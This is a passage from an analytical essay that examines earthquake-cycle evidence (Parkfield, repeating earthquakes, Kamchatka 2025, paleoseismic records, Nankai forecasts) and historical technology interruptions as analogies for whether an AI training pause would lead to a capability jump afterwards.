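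The 1979 map also had successes. Large earthquakes struck red zones in Taiwan in 1986, southern California in 1992 and northern Chile in 1995. But 12 or 13 red zones had no large earthquake, and about 30 orange and green zones did, so listing only the successes would make the map look more accurate than it was. The forecast for Myanmar's gap also had no deadline, so it could be confirmed but never refuted. If the fault had stayed quiet for another century, people would have gone on calling it a gap. Similarly, technologies that advanced quickly after a ban are evidence of stored progress only when considered alongside those that restarted slowly and those that advanced just as quickly without a ban.

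## Measured strain against measured slip: Parkfield, repeating earthquakes and Kamchatka

McCann and Nishenko knew roughly when each stretch of plate boundary had last broken, and their gap forecasts relied mainly on the time since then as a sign of how much strain it held. In a few places, seismologists have measured both how much strain built up and how much an earthquake released. These cases are the closest earthquake science comes to testing the overhang argument, because they show whether the amount of strain stored predicts the amount released.

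### A date for Parkfield

Parkfield is a village on the San Andreas fault in central California. To the north-west the fault creeps steadily, and to the south-east it stays locked between great earthquakes, the last of them in 1857. The section in between, 20 to 25 kilometres long, had earthquakes of about magnitude 6 in 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, and probably two more just before the 1857 earthquake. The average interval was about 22 years.

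In *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment*, Bakun and Lindh (1985) forecast the next Parkfield earthquake for January 1988, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.2 years either way, so they expected it before 1993. They already knew that the time-predictable model, in which a larger earthquake brings a longer wait, did not fit Parkfield. The earthquakes of 1922 and 1934 were the same size to within 10 or 20 per cent, but the next earthquake came 12 years after the first and 32 years after the second.

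Their own model kept the fixed upper limit on strain and also fixed the amount of slip. Each earthquake moves the fault 60 centimetres, which takes about 21 years to build up again at 2.8 centimetres a year. A smaller shock can occasionally set off the earthquake early, as they thought had happened in 1934, but it can never come late because the fault cannot hold more strain than the limit. To forecast the next earthquake, they left out 1934, fitted a straight line to the dates of the other five sequences and extended it by one step.

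Leaving out 1934 made the forecast look much more precise. The same calculation with all six dates gives 1983, give or take about 17 years, so the window would have closed around the start of 2000. The earthquake came on 28 September 2004, almost 17 years after Bakun and Lindh's forecast date. It struck the expected section at magnitude 6.0, so they were right about the place and size. The US Geological Survey had surrounded the fault with instruments to catch warning signs, but the instruments recorded no obvious ones.

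### What the fault had stored

Two years before the earthquake, Jessica Murray and Paul Segall of Stanford University tested the time-predictable model with measurements of the ground. They expressed both the release and the build-up of strain as a moment, which is the stiffness of the rock times the area of the fault times the distance it slips. The model's forecast is then a simple division:

wait = moment released in the last earthquake / moment deficit added each year

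Surveyors had been measuring distances between markers around Parkfield for four decades, and satellite positioning later added more data. The sudden distortion in 1966 showed how much strain the fault had released, and the slow distortion afterwards showed how fast the deficit was growing. Many patterns of slip at depth could produce the same surface movement, so Murray and Segall repeated the calculation thousands of times on resampled data to find the full range that fitted.

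The 1966 earthquake had released between 3.3 and 10 × 10¹⁸ newton metres, and the fault was adding between 0.2 and 0.8 × 10¹⁸ a year. That gave a predicted wait of 7 to 21 years, with 95 per cent confidence. The fault had therefore recovered what it released in 1966 at some point between 1973 and 1987, but by 2002 it still had not slipped again.

Murray and Segall considered whether the nearby Coalinga earthquake of 1983 could explain the delay. It had reduced the stress at Parkfield, but even by the longer estimates, its effect lasted only into the mid-1990s. They also tried a shorter section of fault, the one that probably broke in 1934, and got nearly the same dates.

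The delay made it possible to test the slip-predictable model. The fault had accumulated more strain than it released in 1966. If every earthquake reduced the strain to the same lower limit, the next one would have to release the surplus too, and it would be larger the later it came. Murray and Segall calculated that an earthquake in 2002 would need a magnitude of 6.6 to 6.9. The 2004 earthquake reached only 6.0, so its moment was 8 to 22 times smaller than they had calculated for 2002.

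That comparison exaggerates the shortfall. Magnitude 6.0 describes the slip that produced seismic waves, while the survey measurements also include the slow slip that followed. For the 1966 earthquake, seismic waves gave a moment of 0.9 to 2.1 × 10¹⁸ newton metres, well below the survey figure. Comparing earthquakes by their seismic waves alone is fairer.

| Parkfield earthquake | Years since the previous one | Years until the next one | Magnitude |
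|---|---|---|---|
| 1922 | 21 | 12 | About 6 |
| 1934 | 12 | 32 | About 6 |
| 1966 | 32 | 38 | About 6 |
| 2004 | 38 | – | 6.0 |

Under the slip-predictable model, the 1966 earthquake should have been more than two and a half times as large as the one in 1934, but the two were about equal. Rubinstein and colleagues report that later work by Murray and John Langbein, which included the 2004 earthquake, also found that Parkfield did not fit the model.

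Some of the missing strain may have stayed on the fault, and some may have been released by slow slip. Murray and Langbein also found that different parts of the fault appear to break in successive earthquakes, so it may be wrong to treat the section as having a single store of strain. Elastic rebound could then still be right, but forecasters would have to track the strain on each patch separately.

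### Small earthquakes that repeat

Parkfield's history since 1857 contains only six intervals. For a larger sample, Rubinstein and colleagues turned to repeating earthquakes, which are small earthquakes that repeatedly break the same patch of fault and produce almost identical seismic records. They collected 334 of them in 45 sequences from near Parkfield, off north-eastern Japan and in Taiwan. They could measure relative sizes to within about 7 per cent, whereas ordinary catalogue magnitudes can be wrong by a factor of two in moment. This was as favourable a test as the strain-based models were likely to get.

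For each sequence, the researchers removed one earthquake, fitted the competing rules to the rest and used them to predict the missing one. They compared the time-predictable model with a rule that every interval equals the average, and the slip-predictable model with a rule that every earthquake is the same size. They then shuffled the sizes and intervals within each sequence to see how often a strain-based model would outperform the simpler rule by chance.

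The table shows how many sequences the strain-based model predicted better. The ranges come from three ways of converting seismic records into slip.

| Model that predicted better than the fixed rule | Parkfield (25 sequences) | Japan (14) | Taiwan (6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-predictable | 6–11 | 7–8 | 2–4 |
| Slip-predictable | 0–3 | 0–2 | 0–1 |
| Slip grows with the wait, but not from zero | 14–15 | 3 | 2 |

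The time-predictable model came out ahead about as often on shuffled data as on the real data, so its apparent success may be due to chance. The strictly proportional slip-predictable model hardly ever came out ahead. The last row shows a relaxed version of that model, in which an earthquake has some minimum size even if it immediately follows the previous one. This version came out ahead in more than half of the Parkfield sequences, which would happen by chance less than 1 per cent of the time.

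Longer waits near Parkfield therefore brought slightly larger slips. In a typical sequence, the intervals varied by about 30 per cent around their average and the sizes by about 10 per cent. Even if the wait explained all the variation in size, a wait 30 per cent longer than usual would add only about 10 per cent to the slip. A strict slip-predictable forecast would add 30 per cent, and so would miss by more than a forecast of no change. The researchers also could not tell beforehand which sequences would show the effect, because those that did had no distinctive location, depth, size or average interval.

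In a companion study, the same team compared the models on blocks of rock that stick and slip in a machine, where researchers can measure the loading and every slip directly. The fixed rules again performed better. Friction experiments suggest why the wait affects an earthquake's size, but not proportionally. Rock surfaces in contact gain strength quickly at first, then more and more slowly, so an earthquake that follows soon after another is larger than a proportional rule predicts, as happened in the Parkfield sequences. The logarithmic growth that Beeler and colleagues found fits this pattern.

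Repeating earthquakes occur on faults that mostly creep, so much of the movement never appears as an earthquake, and the share that does probably changes over time. Rubinstein and colleagues accept that this may make repeating earthquakes unsuitable for testing strain-based models. They also discarded sequences in which an interval seemed to have doubled, because they assumed the catalogue had missed an earthquake. If some of those long waits were real, discarding them favoured the fixed-interval rule and removed the cases most useful for testing whether long waits produce large slips.

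Over many years, the total slip in a sequence rises in nearly a straight line, so release does keep pace with loading. The long-run rate alone is enough to predict the total over several decades quite well, but it is little help in predicting whether the next earthquake will be larger or smaller than average.

### Kamchatka, July 2025

The fault at Parkfield released less strain than it had stored, but part of a fault off southern Kamchatka, in the Russian Far East, released about twice as much as it had stored since its last great earthquake.

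The Pacific plate slides under Kamchatka at about 8 centimetres a year. An earthquake of magnitude 8.8 to 9.0 broke the boundary in November 1952, and one of magnitude 8.8 broke nearly the same stretch on 29 July 2025. In the 73 years between the earthquakes, the plates moved just under six metres. The fault could have stored at most that much slip since 1952, and probably stored less, because surveys suggest that parts of it were creeping.

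*Breaking the Cycle* (Yagi, Fukahata and colleagues, 2025) reconstructed the slip from seismic waves under nine combinations of assumptions about the fault's angle and the surrounding rock. The maximum slip ranged from 9.6 to 13.6 metres. *Simple unilateral rupture of the great Mw 8.8 2025 Kamchatka earthquake* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) added satellite radar measurements of the land and checked the result against deep-ocean tsunami sensors. It found a maximum slip of about 14 metres.

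These figures are peaks, and the excess did not extend over the whole fault. According to *The 2025 and 1952 Kamchatka Earthquakes Viewed From Tsunami Waveforms*, three blocks of the modelled fault slipped more than nine metres, but the average was 3.1 metres. The average is lower when a model includes more of the fault that barely moved. Near the epicentre, Liu and colleagues found less than five metres of slip, which they consider a close match for the deficit since 1952. A forecast that the fault would release what it had stored since 1952 would have been roughly right at the north-eastern end, but would have predicted only about half of the peak slip further south-west.

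Seismologists have proposed three explanations, which partly overlap.

One explanation is that the 1952 earthquake left a lot of strain behind. The previous earthquake of similar extent was in 1737. In the 215 years between them, the plates moved about 17 metres, but the peak slip in 1952 was only 10 to 12 metres. That leaves five to seven metres, and adding the six metres since 1952 gives 11 to 13 metres, close to the peak in 2025. This estimate is rough because the slip may have peaked in different places in 1952 and 2025. Liu and colleagues think the southern part of the fault had been holding some of its strain since 1737.

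Yagi and colleagues agree about the leftover strain and add a reason why the fault released it this time. A fault normally stops with considerable stress still on it. They argue that in 2025 the rock kept moving past the point where the forces balanced. Some aftershocks in the area of greatest slip moved in the opposite direction to the main earthquake, as expected if the stress there had reversed. No such earthquakes appear in the record for that area before July 2025. The slip also sped up twice in the same place, reaching six to nine metres before the second burst and 10 to 14 metres after it.

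The third explanation is that the two earthquakes broke the boundary at different depths. If the 1952 earthquake mainly broke the shallow part, near the ocean trench, a deeper patch could have stayed locked and kept its older strain, which would have been building for longer than the 73 years between the earthquakes. Liu and colleagues provide some support for this. They place most of the 2025 slip at depths of 15 to 30 kilometres, with little near the trench, and point out that the 1952 earthquake sent larger waves to Hawaii.

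Yagi and colleagues reject this explanation, arguing that an older reconstruction put the 1952 slip too far north-west because it ignored effects that slightly slow a tsunami. The flooding along the nearby coast in 1952 requires large slip further offshore, in the area that moved more than nine metres in 2025. Tide gauges also recorded broadly similar waves in the first hour of both tsunamis.

Part of the disagreement comes from the assumed shape of the fault. Liu and colleagues found substantial slip near the trench when they modelled the fault as a flat surface. Most of that slip disappeared, and the model matched the tsunami better, when they used a curved surface based on the known shape of the plate. Yagi and colleagues used flat surfaces, although their method allows for errors in the fault's shape. The evidence for mainly deeper slip in 2025 therefore looks somewhat stronger, but it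 does not establish which part of the fault broke in 1952.

All three explanations involve strain from before 1952, but they differ on how much strain remains. Yagi and colleagues think the area of greatest slip has almost none left, so the next earthquake of this size should take much longer than 73 years. If the shallow part broke in 1952 and hardly moved in 2025, it could still have enough strain for up to six metres of slip.

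### A long-standing warning for the same coast

The Soviet seismologist Sergey Fedotov began forecasting earthquakes along this coast in 1965. He marked the gaps between past earthquakes of magnitude 7.75 or more as the likely sites of the next ones. He later also used the rate of small earthquakes and the energy earthquakes had recently released, which he believed rose in the last years before a great earthquake. *Long-Term Earthquake Prediction by S. A. Fedotov for the Kuril–Kamchatka Arc*, a review written after the 2025 earthquake, presents that earthquake as convincing confirmation of his method.

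The method has still had some success in forecasting where large earthquakes would strike. All five earthquakes of magnitude 7.75 or more between 1965 and 1985 struck in gaps that Fedotov had marked, and by the early 1980s he had identified the region where the 2025 earthquake began. Builders could use his warnings about location even without a reliable date. According to the review, his work guided the strengthening of buildings in Kamchatka, which helps to explain why the 2025 earthquake killed nobody directly.

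The evidence for the timing is weaker. Fedotov estimated the average cycle at 140 years, give or take 60, so the 73 years between the 1952 and 2025 earthquakes fall just short of the lower end. A 2019 forecast gave a 50.4 per cent chance of a great earthquake in the area within five years, but the earthquake seems to have come after that window closed in 2024. This doesn't refute the forecast, which gave roughly even odds, but it is hardly a success.

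Fedotov's probabilities for smaller earthquakes from 1965 to 1985 were also too high. He gave earthquakes of magnitude 6.25 to 7 a 50 per cent chance, and they occurred in 12 of 37 cases. He gave those of magnitude 5.75 to 6.25 an 80 per cent chance, and they occurred in 24 of 37. To judge his success with the largest earthquakes, one would also need to know what share of the coast he had marked.

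With a threshold of magnitude 7.75, the forecast gave little information about size. An earthquake of magnitude 8.8 releases nearly 40 times as much energy as one of 7.75, and Fedotov treated earthquakes above 8.2 as a separate class. As in Myanmar, the forecast was most useful for location.

### Why the build-up is neither a floor nor a ceiling

Leaving slow slip aside, the slip in an earthquake equals the deficit built up since the last one, plus what was left over from before, minus what is left over afterwards. A forecast based only on what has built up since the last earthquake assumes that the two leftovers are equal. On the Kamchatka patch, about six metres of deficit had built up but the fault slipped about 12 metres, so the leftover fell by about six metres. By contrast, the 1966 Parkfield earthquake came 32 years after the previous one but released only 7 to 21 years' worth of loading,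 assuming the fault loaded at the same rate before 1966 as afterwards. At least 11 years' worth remained or was released by slow slip.

The usual overhang argument about an AI pause counts only the growth in chips and methods during the pause. It leaves out the unused capacity that already existed when the pause began and whatever developers leave unused after it ends.

If developers could not quickly use everything that had accumulated during a pause, the release would resemble Parkfield's. The catch-up fraction would be below 1 even with a perfect measurement of the growth in chips.

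A release like Kamchatka's would require developers to use capacity that was already unused before the pause. One source is the AI computing power that the largest developers don't use, which Epoch AI estimates is at least half of the world's total. If a treaty collapsed and governments raced to build the strongest model, they might seize much of this computing power for training. Capabilities could then rise above their old trend, and the catch-up fraction would exceed 1. The emergency would explain more of this jump than the pause would, because a government could seize the same chips without a pause. But the jump would still be larger than one would predict from the length of the pause.

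The repeating earthquakes suggest instead forecasting the average of previous releases, adjusted only slightly for the length of the wait. Nobody can do that for general pauses in frontier AI, because there have been none. The finding that slip increases only slightly with the wait also applies only partly to AI, because a fault can slip by nearly its usual amount after a short wait, whereas a one-day ban would store almost nothing.

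Yagi and colleagues conclude that forecasters need to know the absolute level of stress and slip deficit on a fault, not just the change since the last earthquake. Those levels are very hard to measure many kilometres underground, but chips are easier to count. A government planning to end a pause could estimate all the computing power developers might use, including chips then doing other work, and compare it with what the best existing model needed for training. That would give it an upper limit on the immediate growth in training compute, but not on the gain from better algorithms, and it would not show how much of the extra compute or the better algorithms developers would manage to use.

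## Long earthquake records and official forecasts: where memory survives

The tests of the Pacific gap forecasts covered about two decades, but a stretch of fault may go centuries between great earthquakes. To look further back, geologists dig trenches across a fault, find the layers of soil that old earthquakes broke, and radiocarbon-date the plant remains above and below each break. In lakes, they look for layers of mud that slid down the slopes during strong shaking. Some of these records cover thousands of years. They are the best evidence that faults have memory, meaning that the chance of an earthquake depends on when earlier ones happened.

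The usual measure of regularity is aperiodicity, which is 0 for perfectly regular earthquakes, 1 for a Poisson process and more than 1 for clusters separated by long gaps. Seismologists call everything between 0 and 1 quasi-periodic. *Issues in Characterization of Earthquake Sequences by Aperiodicity and Long-Term Fault Memory* criticises this label because it covers both nearly regular and nearly random faults.

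### Most faults look more regular than chance

A short random sequence of earthquakes can look regular by chance. In *Do Large Earthquakes Occur at Regular Intervals Through Time?*, Williams, Davis and Goodwin (2019) allowed for this and for dating errors when they tested 31 published records against random sequences. They classed 18 of the records (58 per cent) as quasi-periodic because the probability of random recurrence was below 10 per cent. If earthquakes on all 31 faults were random, only about three records should have met that threshold. Quasi-periodic faults were about as common inside plates as at their boundaries.

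Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2024) found in *Earthquake forecasting from paleoseismic records* that, of 93 fault segments around the world, 82 were quasi-periodic, six were close to a Poisson process and five were clustered. The 88 per cent quasi-periodic share is probably too high because many of the records are short. The researchers accepted any record with at least five earthquakes, which gives only four intervals, and only 14 records had more than ten.

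Their forecasting test is more convincing. They removed the latest earthquake from each record and tried to forecast its date, using an average of five models weighted by how well each fitted the fault. This forecast had a smaller squared error than the Poisson model's on 77 of the 93 segments. But it was overconfident, since its 95 per cent ranges contained the true date on only 79 segments, rather than the expected total of about 88. The Poisson model's ranges contained the date on 89, but they were twice as wide on average.

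Earthquakes are very rare on all five clustered faults. More generally, Wang and colleagues found that faults with more frequent earthquakes tend to have them more regularly. Elastic rebound therefore seems to describe faults with frequent earthquakes better than faults with rare ones, where several earthquakes may come fairly close together before a very long gap.

### The Alpine Fault and a lake in Nepal

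New Zealand's Alpine Fault is the best single case for memory. GNS Science's *8000-year quake record improves understanding of Alpine Fault* (2012) reports evidence of 24 ruptures since 6000 BC, which gives 23 intervals. These intervals average about 330 years, according to the University of Nevada, Reno's *Alpine Fault study shows new evidence for regular magnitude 8 earthquakes*.

Oskin, Lau and Scharer (2026), in *Complex Earthquake-Cycle Behavior Revealed by Distributions of Paleoseismic Inter-Event Times*, measured how steeply the hazard rate rises on several faults. They used a Weibull model, in which

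*h*(*t*) ∝ *t*^*k*

An exponent *k* of zero gives the Poisson model, and larger values give more regular earthquakes. On the Alpine Fault, *k* is at least 2 (an aperiodicity of about 0.36 or less), so the hazard rate at least quadruples when the wait doubles. On the San Andreas and San Jacinto faults in California, *k* is 1 or less. At Wrightwood, on the San Andreas, *k* is about 0.8, so doubling the wait multiplies the hazard rate by only 1.7.

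The difference may come from how much of each fault breaks at once. Nine of the last 20 Alpine Fault earthquakes broke more than 300 kilometres, compared with two of 36 on the southern San Andreas. *Earthquake-Cycle Modality Revealed by Paleoseismic Inter-Event Time Distributions* (Oskin, Scharer and Lau, 2025) suggests that after an earthquake breaks the whole Alpine Fault, more and more of it recovers and becomes able to start the next one. On the California faults, partial ruptures away from a given site reduce the chance that an earthquake will start in the ruptured sections and run through that site.

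Even for the Alpine Fault, forecasts differ widely. Victoria University of Wellington's *Alpine Fault quake risk higher than experts thought* (2021) gives a 75 per cent chance of an earthquake of magnitude 7 or more in 50 years, while Wang and colleagues give 27 per cent for a large one at the southern end. A Poisson model with an average interval of 330 years would give 14 per cent. The size of the earthquakes is also less regular than their timing. Some ruptures stop at a barrier and reach about magnitude 7, while others pass through it and reach 8 or more.

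The strongest recent evidence against regular recurrence comes from Lake Rara in western Nepal. Ghazoui, Grasso and colleagues (2026), in *Occurrence of major earthquakes is as stochastic as smaller ones*, counted 50 earthquake layers in 6,000 years of mud. The intervals between earthquakes had an aperiodicity of 0.90 and were consistent with a Poisson process, except that earthquakes were unusually common for about 150 years after an earlier one. They also found that aperiodicity tends to rise with the number of earthquakes in records from around the world, so they suspect that much of the apparent regularity comes from short records.

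Short records are a problem, but a lake is a poor place to test whether individual faults have memory. Lake Rara records strong shaking from any fault within roughly 150 to 200 kilometres. If 20 such faults each slipped exactly every 2,400 years, with unrelated starting dates, the lake would shake every 120 years on average, as Lake Rara did, but the intervals would look nearly random. Sites that record shaking from many faults also record more earthquakes, which could explain part of the link between long records and irregularity.

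The same mixing affects whole regions. *Timing of large earthquakes follows a 'devil's staircase' pattern* (2020), by Yuxuan Chen and colleagues, reports clusters, long, irregular gaps and few periodic sequences in regional and worldwide earthquakes. Individual faults within those regions could still be regular, though mixing alone would not produce the clusters.

### Why California's forecast still uses a clock

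UCERF3, the California forecast by Field, Biasi and colleagues, lets a rupture spread from one fault section to another. But the elastic-rebound part of its forecast for each section still uses the Brownian passage time model, which counts time only from the last earthquake. New Zealand's 2022 national forecast does the same, according to Wang and colleagues.

Ignoring elapsed time is hard to defend, because the pooled records contradict the Poisson model for most well-studied faults. Few faults have records long enough to support a more complicated model.

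On the Mojave section of the San Andreas, however, the choice of model currently makes only a moderate difference. Large earthquakes there come every 135 years on average, and the last was in 1857. *A More Realistic Earthquake Probability Model Using Long-Term Fault Memory* (Neely, Salditch and colleagues, 2022) gives a 20 per cent chance of another within 30 years of 2022 under the Poisson model and 34 per cent under the Brownian one. The Brownian forecast ranges from 20 to more than 80 per cent as the model's parameters vary to reflect the uncertainty in the record.

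California may also be an unusual place to generalise from. *Why closed seismic cycles matter for time-dependent seismic hazard* (Mouslopoulou, Nicol and colleagues, 2026) compares 210 faults and finds that California's are outliers, because they have been quiet for so long relative to their usual intervals. Elsewhere, the records fit renewal models. *Can Earthquake Clustering Explain the Paleo-Event Hiatus in California?* tests three models of this quiet period. Even the most favourable one, in which earthquakes trigger others over long distances and times, gives only a 6 per cent chance of so few large earthquakes in a century.

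Part of the explanation may be that we are more likely to be living in a long interval than a short one, because long intervals take up more time. At a random moment, the average time since the last earthquake is

*m*(1 + *a*²) / 2

where *m* is the mean interval and *a* the aperiodicity. On a perfectly regular fault this is half the mean interval, but under a Poisson process it is the whole of it. Dascher-Cousineau and Oskin (2025), in *The waiting-time paradox and the recurrence of earthquakes*, estimate 60 to 80 per cent for many faults, including the San Andreas. A fault that has passed its average interval is therefore less unusual than the word "overdue" implies.

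### Two probabilities for the Nankai Trough

The Nankai Trough, off Japan's Pacific coast, has produced at least nine huge earthquakes since 684, usually 100 to 150 years apart. The last was in 1946. From 2013, a government committee used the time-predictable model to forecast the next one. The harbour at Murotsu rises in these earthquakes, and the committee used the uplift to measure the strain each one released. The 1946 uplift implied a shorter wait than average, so the forecast was high. The committee initially put the chance of another such earthquake within 30 years at 60 to 70 per cent, and by January 2025 its estimate had risen to 75 to 82 per cent (Fortune, 2025).

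This calculation used uplift from only three earthquakes, in 1707, 1854 and 1946, which give two complete intervals. Critics pointed out that it ignored errors in the uplift figures and that the committee used this model for no other earthquake, which might have inflated the probability. The Asia Business Daily's *Should We Cancel Trips to Japan?* adds that the historical documents are ambiguous and that construction work may have altered the ground.

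In September 2025 the committee replaced its single figure with two. A model that combines the Brownian and time-predictable models and allows for errors in the uplift gives 60 to 94.5 per cent or higher, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Revises Nankai Trough Megaquake Probability* (2025). The ordinary Brownian model, which the committee uses for other earthquakes, gives 20 to 50 per cent. JST's *Nankai Trough megaquake* (2025) explains that the committee could not say which model was scientifically better, but preferred to emphasise the higher figure because it is safer to act when in doubt.

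No new ground movement prompted the revision. A Poisson model, which takes no account of when the last earthquake happened, would give 18 to 26 per cent with intervals of 100 to 150 years, so the bottom of the lower range is close to a forecast without memory. Wang and colleagues, using a record of eight earthquakes, give only 14 per cent, even over a longer window of 50 years. Everyone agrees that the plates are loading the fault, yet the forecast varies several-fold depending on the model and the list of earthquakes used. A single published figure for the jump after an AI pause would also depend on a choice of model, which readers could not see from the figure alone.

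### Earthquakes that leave some strain behind

*Earthquake supercycles and long term fault memory* (Salditch and colleagues, 2020) proposed a model in which an earthquake may release only part of the strain stored on a fault. The chance of another earthquake then depends on several earlier intervals between earthquakes as well as the time since the last one. Neely and colleagues, including Salditch, turned this model into a forecasting method.

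Their simplest example has 11 levels of strain. At level *n*, the chance of an earthquake in the next time step is

(*n* − 1) / 10

A quiet step raises the strain by one level, and an earthquake lowers it by three, though never below level 1. These rules could produce the following sequence.

| Step | Level of strain | Chance of an earthquake | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | Rises from 1 to 7 | Rises from 0% to 60% | Quiet |
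| 8 | 8 | 70% | Earthquake; strain falls to 5 |
| 9 | 5 | 40% | Earthquake; strain falls to 2 |
| 10–11 | Rises from 2 to 3 | Rises from 10% to 20% | Quiet |
| 12 | 4 | 30% | Earthquake; strain falls to 1 |
| 13 | 1 | 0% | Quiet |

So much strain built up during the long gap that the earthquake in step 8 could not release it all. The chance of at least one more earthquake in the next two steps was then 70 per cent. After the earthquake in step 12, which released all the strain, that chance was only 10 per cent. Long gaps therefore tend to lead to clusters, which use up the strain and make another gap more likely.

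The San Andreas may have behaved this way at Pallett Creek, where geologists have dated earthquakes to 1508, 1812 and 1857. In the version of the model that best fits the whole record, an earthquake releases 175 years' worth of strain, and each year's worth of stored strain adds 0.008 percentage points to the annual chance of an earthquake. The 1812 earthquake followed 304 quiet years, so it would have left about 129 years' worth unreleased. The chance of another earthquake within 45 years would then have been about 42 per cent, compared with 8 per cent if the 1812 earthquake had released all the strain.

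Neely and colleagues also made the forecast using only the record up to 1812, and their own model gave 41 per cent, compared with 27 per cent for the Poisson model and 1 per cent for the Brownian model. This is only one success, and the model was built to explain gaps and clusters like those in this record. For the previous earthquake, every model they tried predicted a much shorter wait than the actual 304 years. Standard measures of fit also did not distinguish between the models.

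The models' forecasts differ more for later periods. If the Mojave section stays quiet until 2050, the long-term memory model gives a 39 per cent chance of an earthquake in the following 30 years, compared with 34 per cent for the Brownian model. In *A New Earthquake Recurrence Model That Better Reflects the Strain Accumulation* (Neely, Salditch and colleagues, 2023), a generalised version of the long-term memory model gives a probability about 60 per cent higher than other models' after another 80 quiet years. The Brownian forecast levels off, but the long-term memory forecast keeps rising because the model assumes that every quiet year adds strain.

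If leftover strain were important on most faults, short intervals should tend to follow long ones. Wang and colleagues left the model out of their study because earlier work had found no significant correlation between successive intervals on the vast majority of faults. However, the records may be too short to show a correlation. In *Burstiness and memory of large subduction earthquakes*, Corbi, Latypova and colleagues (2026) shortened long earthquake sequences from laboratory fault models or removed earthquakes from them. The measured correlation between successive intervals changed substantially, while the measured regularity changed less. Geologists can therefore detect rough regularity more easily than they can tell whether a fault carries strain from one cycle to the next.

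### The conditions for detecting memory

*A Discussion of Elastic Rebound, Earthquake Recurrence and Characteristic Earthquakes* (Ellsworth and Weldon, 2010) notes that regular repeats are most common on faults isolated from disturbances. The Alpine Fault is relatively isolated, has a simple shape and a long record, and is loaded by fast-moving plates. Memory is much harder to detect where neighbouring ruptures overlap, as on the southern San Andreas, or where earthquakes are so rare that a record contains only four or five intervals. Failing to detect memory in such places does not show that it is absent. Dating errors add to the difficulty because they can make earthquakes look more clustered than they were, as *Age Uncertainty in Recurrence Analysis of Paleoseismic Records* (Kempf and Moernaut, 2021) shows.

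After 18 years of digging at Wrightwood, Weldon and colleagues had dated 15 earthquakes over the past 1,500 years, including one inferred from neighbouring sites, with intervals of 31 to 165 years. Even with this record, they could reject a Poisson process, which has no memory, with only about 70 per cent confidence. Between about 600 and 900, the fault released strain at three times its average rate, which suggests that some of the strain had built up over many earlier cycles. Earthquakes also tended to come sooner when estimated strain was high, though this pattern depends heavily on a single long interval.

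However, the strain level did not predict earthquake size. It accounted for about 1 per cent of the variation in how far the fault slipped. The slip estimates are rough and come from one site, so a modest relationship could have been missed, but a close one is unlikely.

The long records therefore support memory in the timing of earthquakes much better than memory in their size. For AI, the idea that a pause becomes more likely to collapse as pressure builds is thus more plausible than the idea that its length would predict the size of the jump. Even the evidence on timing comes mainly from faults under steady loading with little outside interference. In an AI pause, rival companies and governments would react to one another, and the supply of chips could speed up or slow down. Those conditions would make any memory difficult to detect, especially from one or two pauses.

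## Technologies that were stopped and restarted

There are no AI pauses to study, so the closest substitute for an earthquake catalogue is the history of other technologies that stopped and started again. In *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger searched that history and summed up his answer as "No".

He used two collections of data. One has 135 entries, most of which track a technology's average cost and the quantity produced. The other has 21 case studies by AI Impacts, most of which track record performances. He searched the resulting several hundred graphs for a clear upward trend, then a flat stretch, then fast growth back to the old trend line. When a graph came close to this pattern, he checked the cause. He counted a case as an overhang only if something outside the technology, such as a war or a law, had caused the stop and better inputs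 had driven the recovery. He also tried to think of technologies that governments had banned and later fully permitted.

### Jet engines and fast cars

Heninger found only one series in which growth sped up after an outside interruption, the land speed record. John Cobb drove at about 370 miles per hour in 1939. The Second World War then stopped record attempts, and Cobb reached 394 in 1947. Hardly anyone beat that speed until 1963, when Craig Breedlove passed 400 in a jet-powered car. By the end of 1965 the record was about 600.

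Engineers had developed jet engines for military aircraft during the war, so an important input improved while record attempts were suspended. But the new records fell slightly short of the line that Heninger had fitted to the years 1920 to 1940, and they stopped again after two years. The delay also fits the overhang argument poorly. The fast growth came 18 years after the war ended in 1945, because private buyers could not easily get jet engines until after the Boeing 707 airliner entered service in 1958. After an earlier pause in the same series, growth resumed at the old rate.

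Few people spent much on breaking this record. Heninger suggests that if it had mattered more, somebody would have put a jet engine in a car sooner and the record would have grown more smoothly. Racing cars also account for almost none of the demand for jet engines, so a halt to racing could not slow the engines' development. An AI pause could slow the development of advanced chips, because AI developers buy a large share of them.

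### Slowdowns that nobody imposed

The graph of optical fibre capacity looks most like an overhang, because capacity levelled off and then climbed back to its trend. Heninger excluded it because the cause was technical. Most generations of fibre needed one major change in design, but the fourth needed three at once, so it arrived late and brought a larger gain. Progress in particle accelerators also slowed as each design reached its limits and sped up when physicists invented another.

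Leaving these cases out is right for a question about bans, because a ban on AI training would hold back developers who already had everything they needed. These cases are closer to Bostrom's original overhang, in which everything except one piece is ready, and they show that a technology can return to its trend when that piece arrives.

Prohibition, which banned alcoholic drinks in the United States from 1920 to 1933, was imposed on the industry from outside and largely reversed. American industry improved a great deal in those years, and other countries kept brewing and distilling. Heninger could not find comparable costs from before and after the ban. Americans drank less after repeal than before Prohibition, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper. This is weak evidence, though, because the Depression, taxes and legal restrictions could also have reduced drinking.

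Heninger's last example is nuclear power, which was getting cheaper in the 1960s until tighter safety rules helped to reverse the trend. Had the old trend continued, new reactors would now be about a million times cheaper than they are. Advocates of nuclear power hope only that relaxing the rules would make reactors ten times cheaper, so Heninger concludes that even optimists do not expect an overhang. But he fitted the trend to construction costs from just four years, 1963 to 1966, and the cost of concrete and steel limits how cheap any reactor can get. The rules also remain in place, so the example shows only what people expect to happen. One commenter saw it as a real overhang, because engineers have designed better reactors that hardly anyone has built. The commenter still expected slow growth at first, because the industry would have to train its workforce again.

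### Warships after the naval treaties

Readers offered a stronger counter-example. The Washington treaty of 1922 and its successors limited the major navies until the end of 1936. Aircraft kept improving during those years, from biplanes to much more powerful monoplanes. After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941, the United States built warships faster than ever. One commenter counted seven large aircraft carriers and one small escort carrier at the start of the war. If an escort carrier counts as 30 per cent of a large one, the American carrier force had grown more than eightfold by 1945. The navy's total tonnage rose from about 2 million to 11 million in five years.

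Heninger found tonnage figures for many navies from 1865 to 2011, which seemed to show an overhang for the United States and perhaps Italy, but not for the other great powers. A naval-history blogger then persuaded him not to trust the figures. They mix warships with supply ships and active ships with reserves, and in places they seem to be wrong by a factor of ten. Apparently no dataset for these years is accurate even to within a factor of two.

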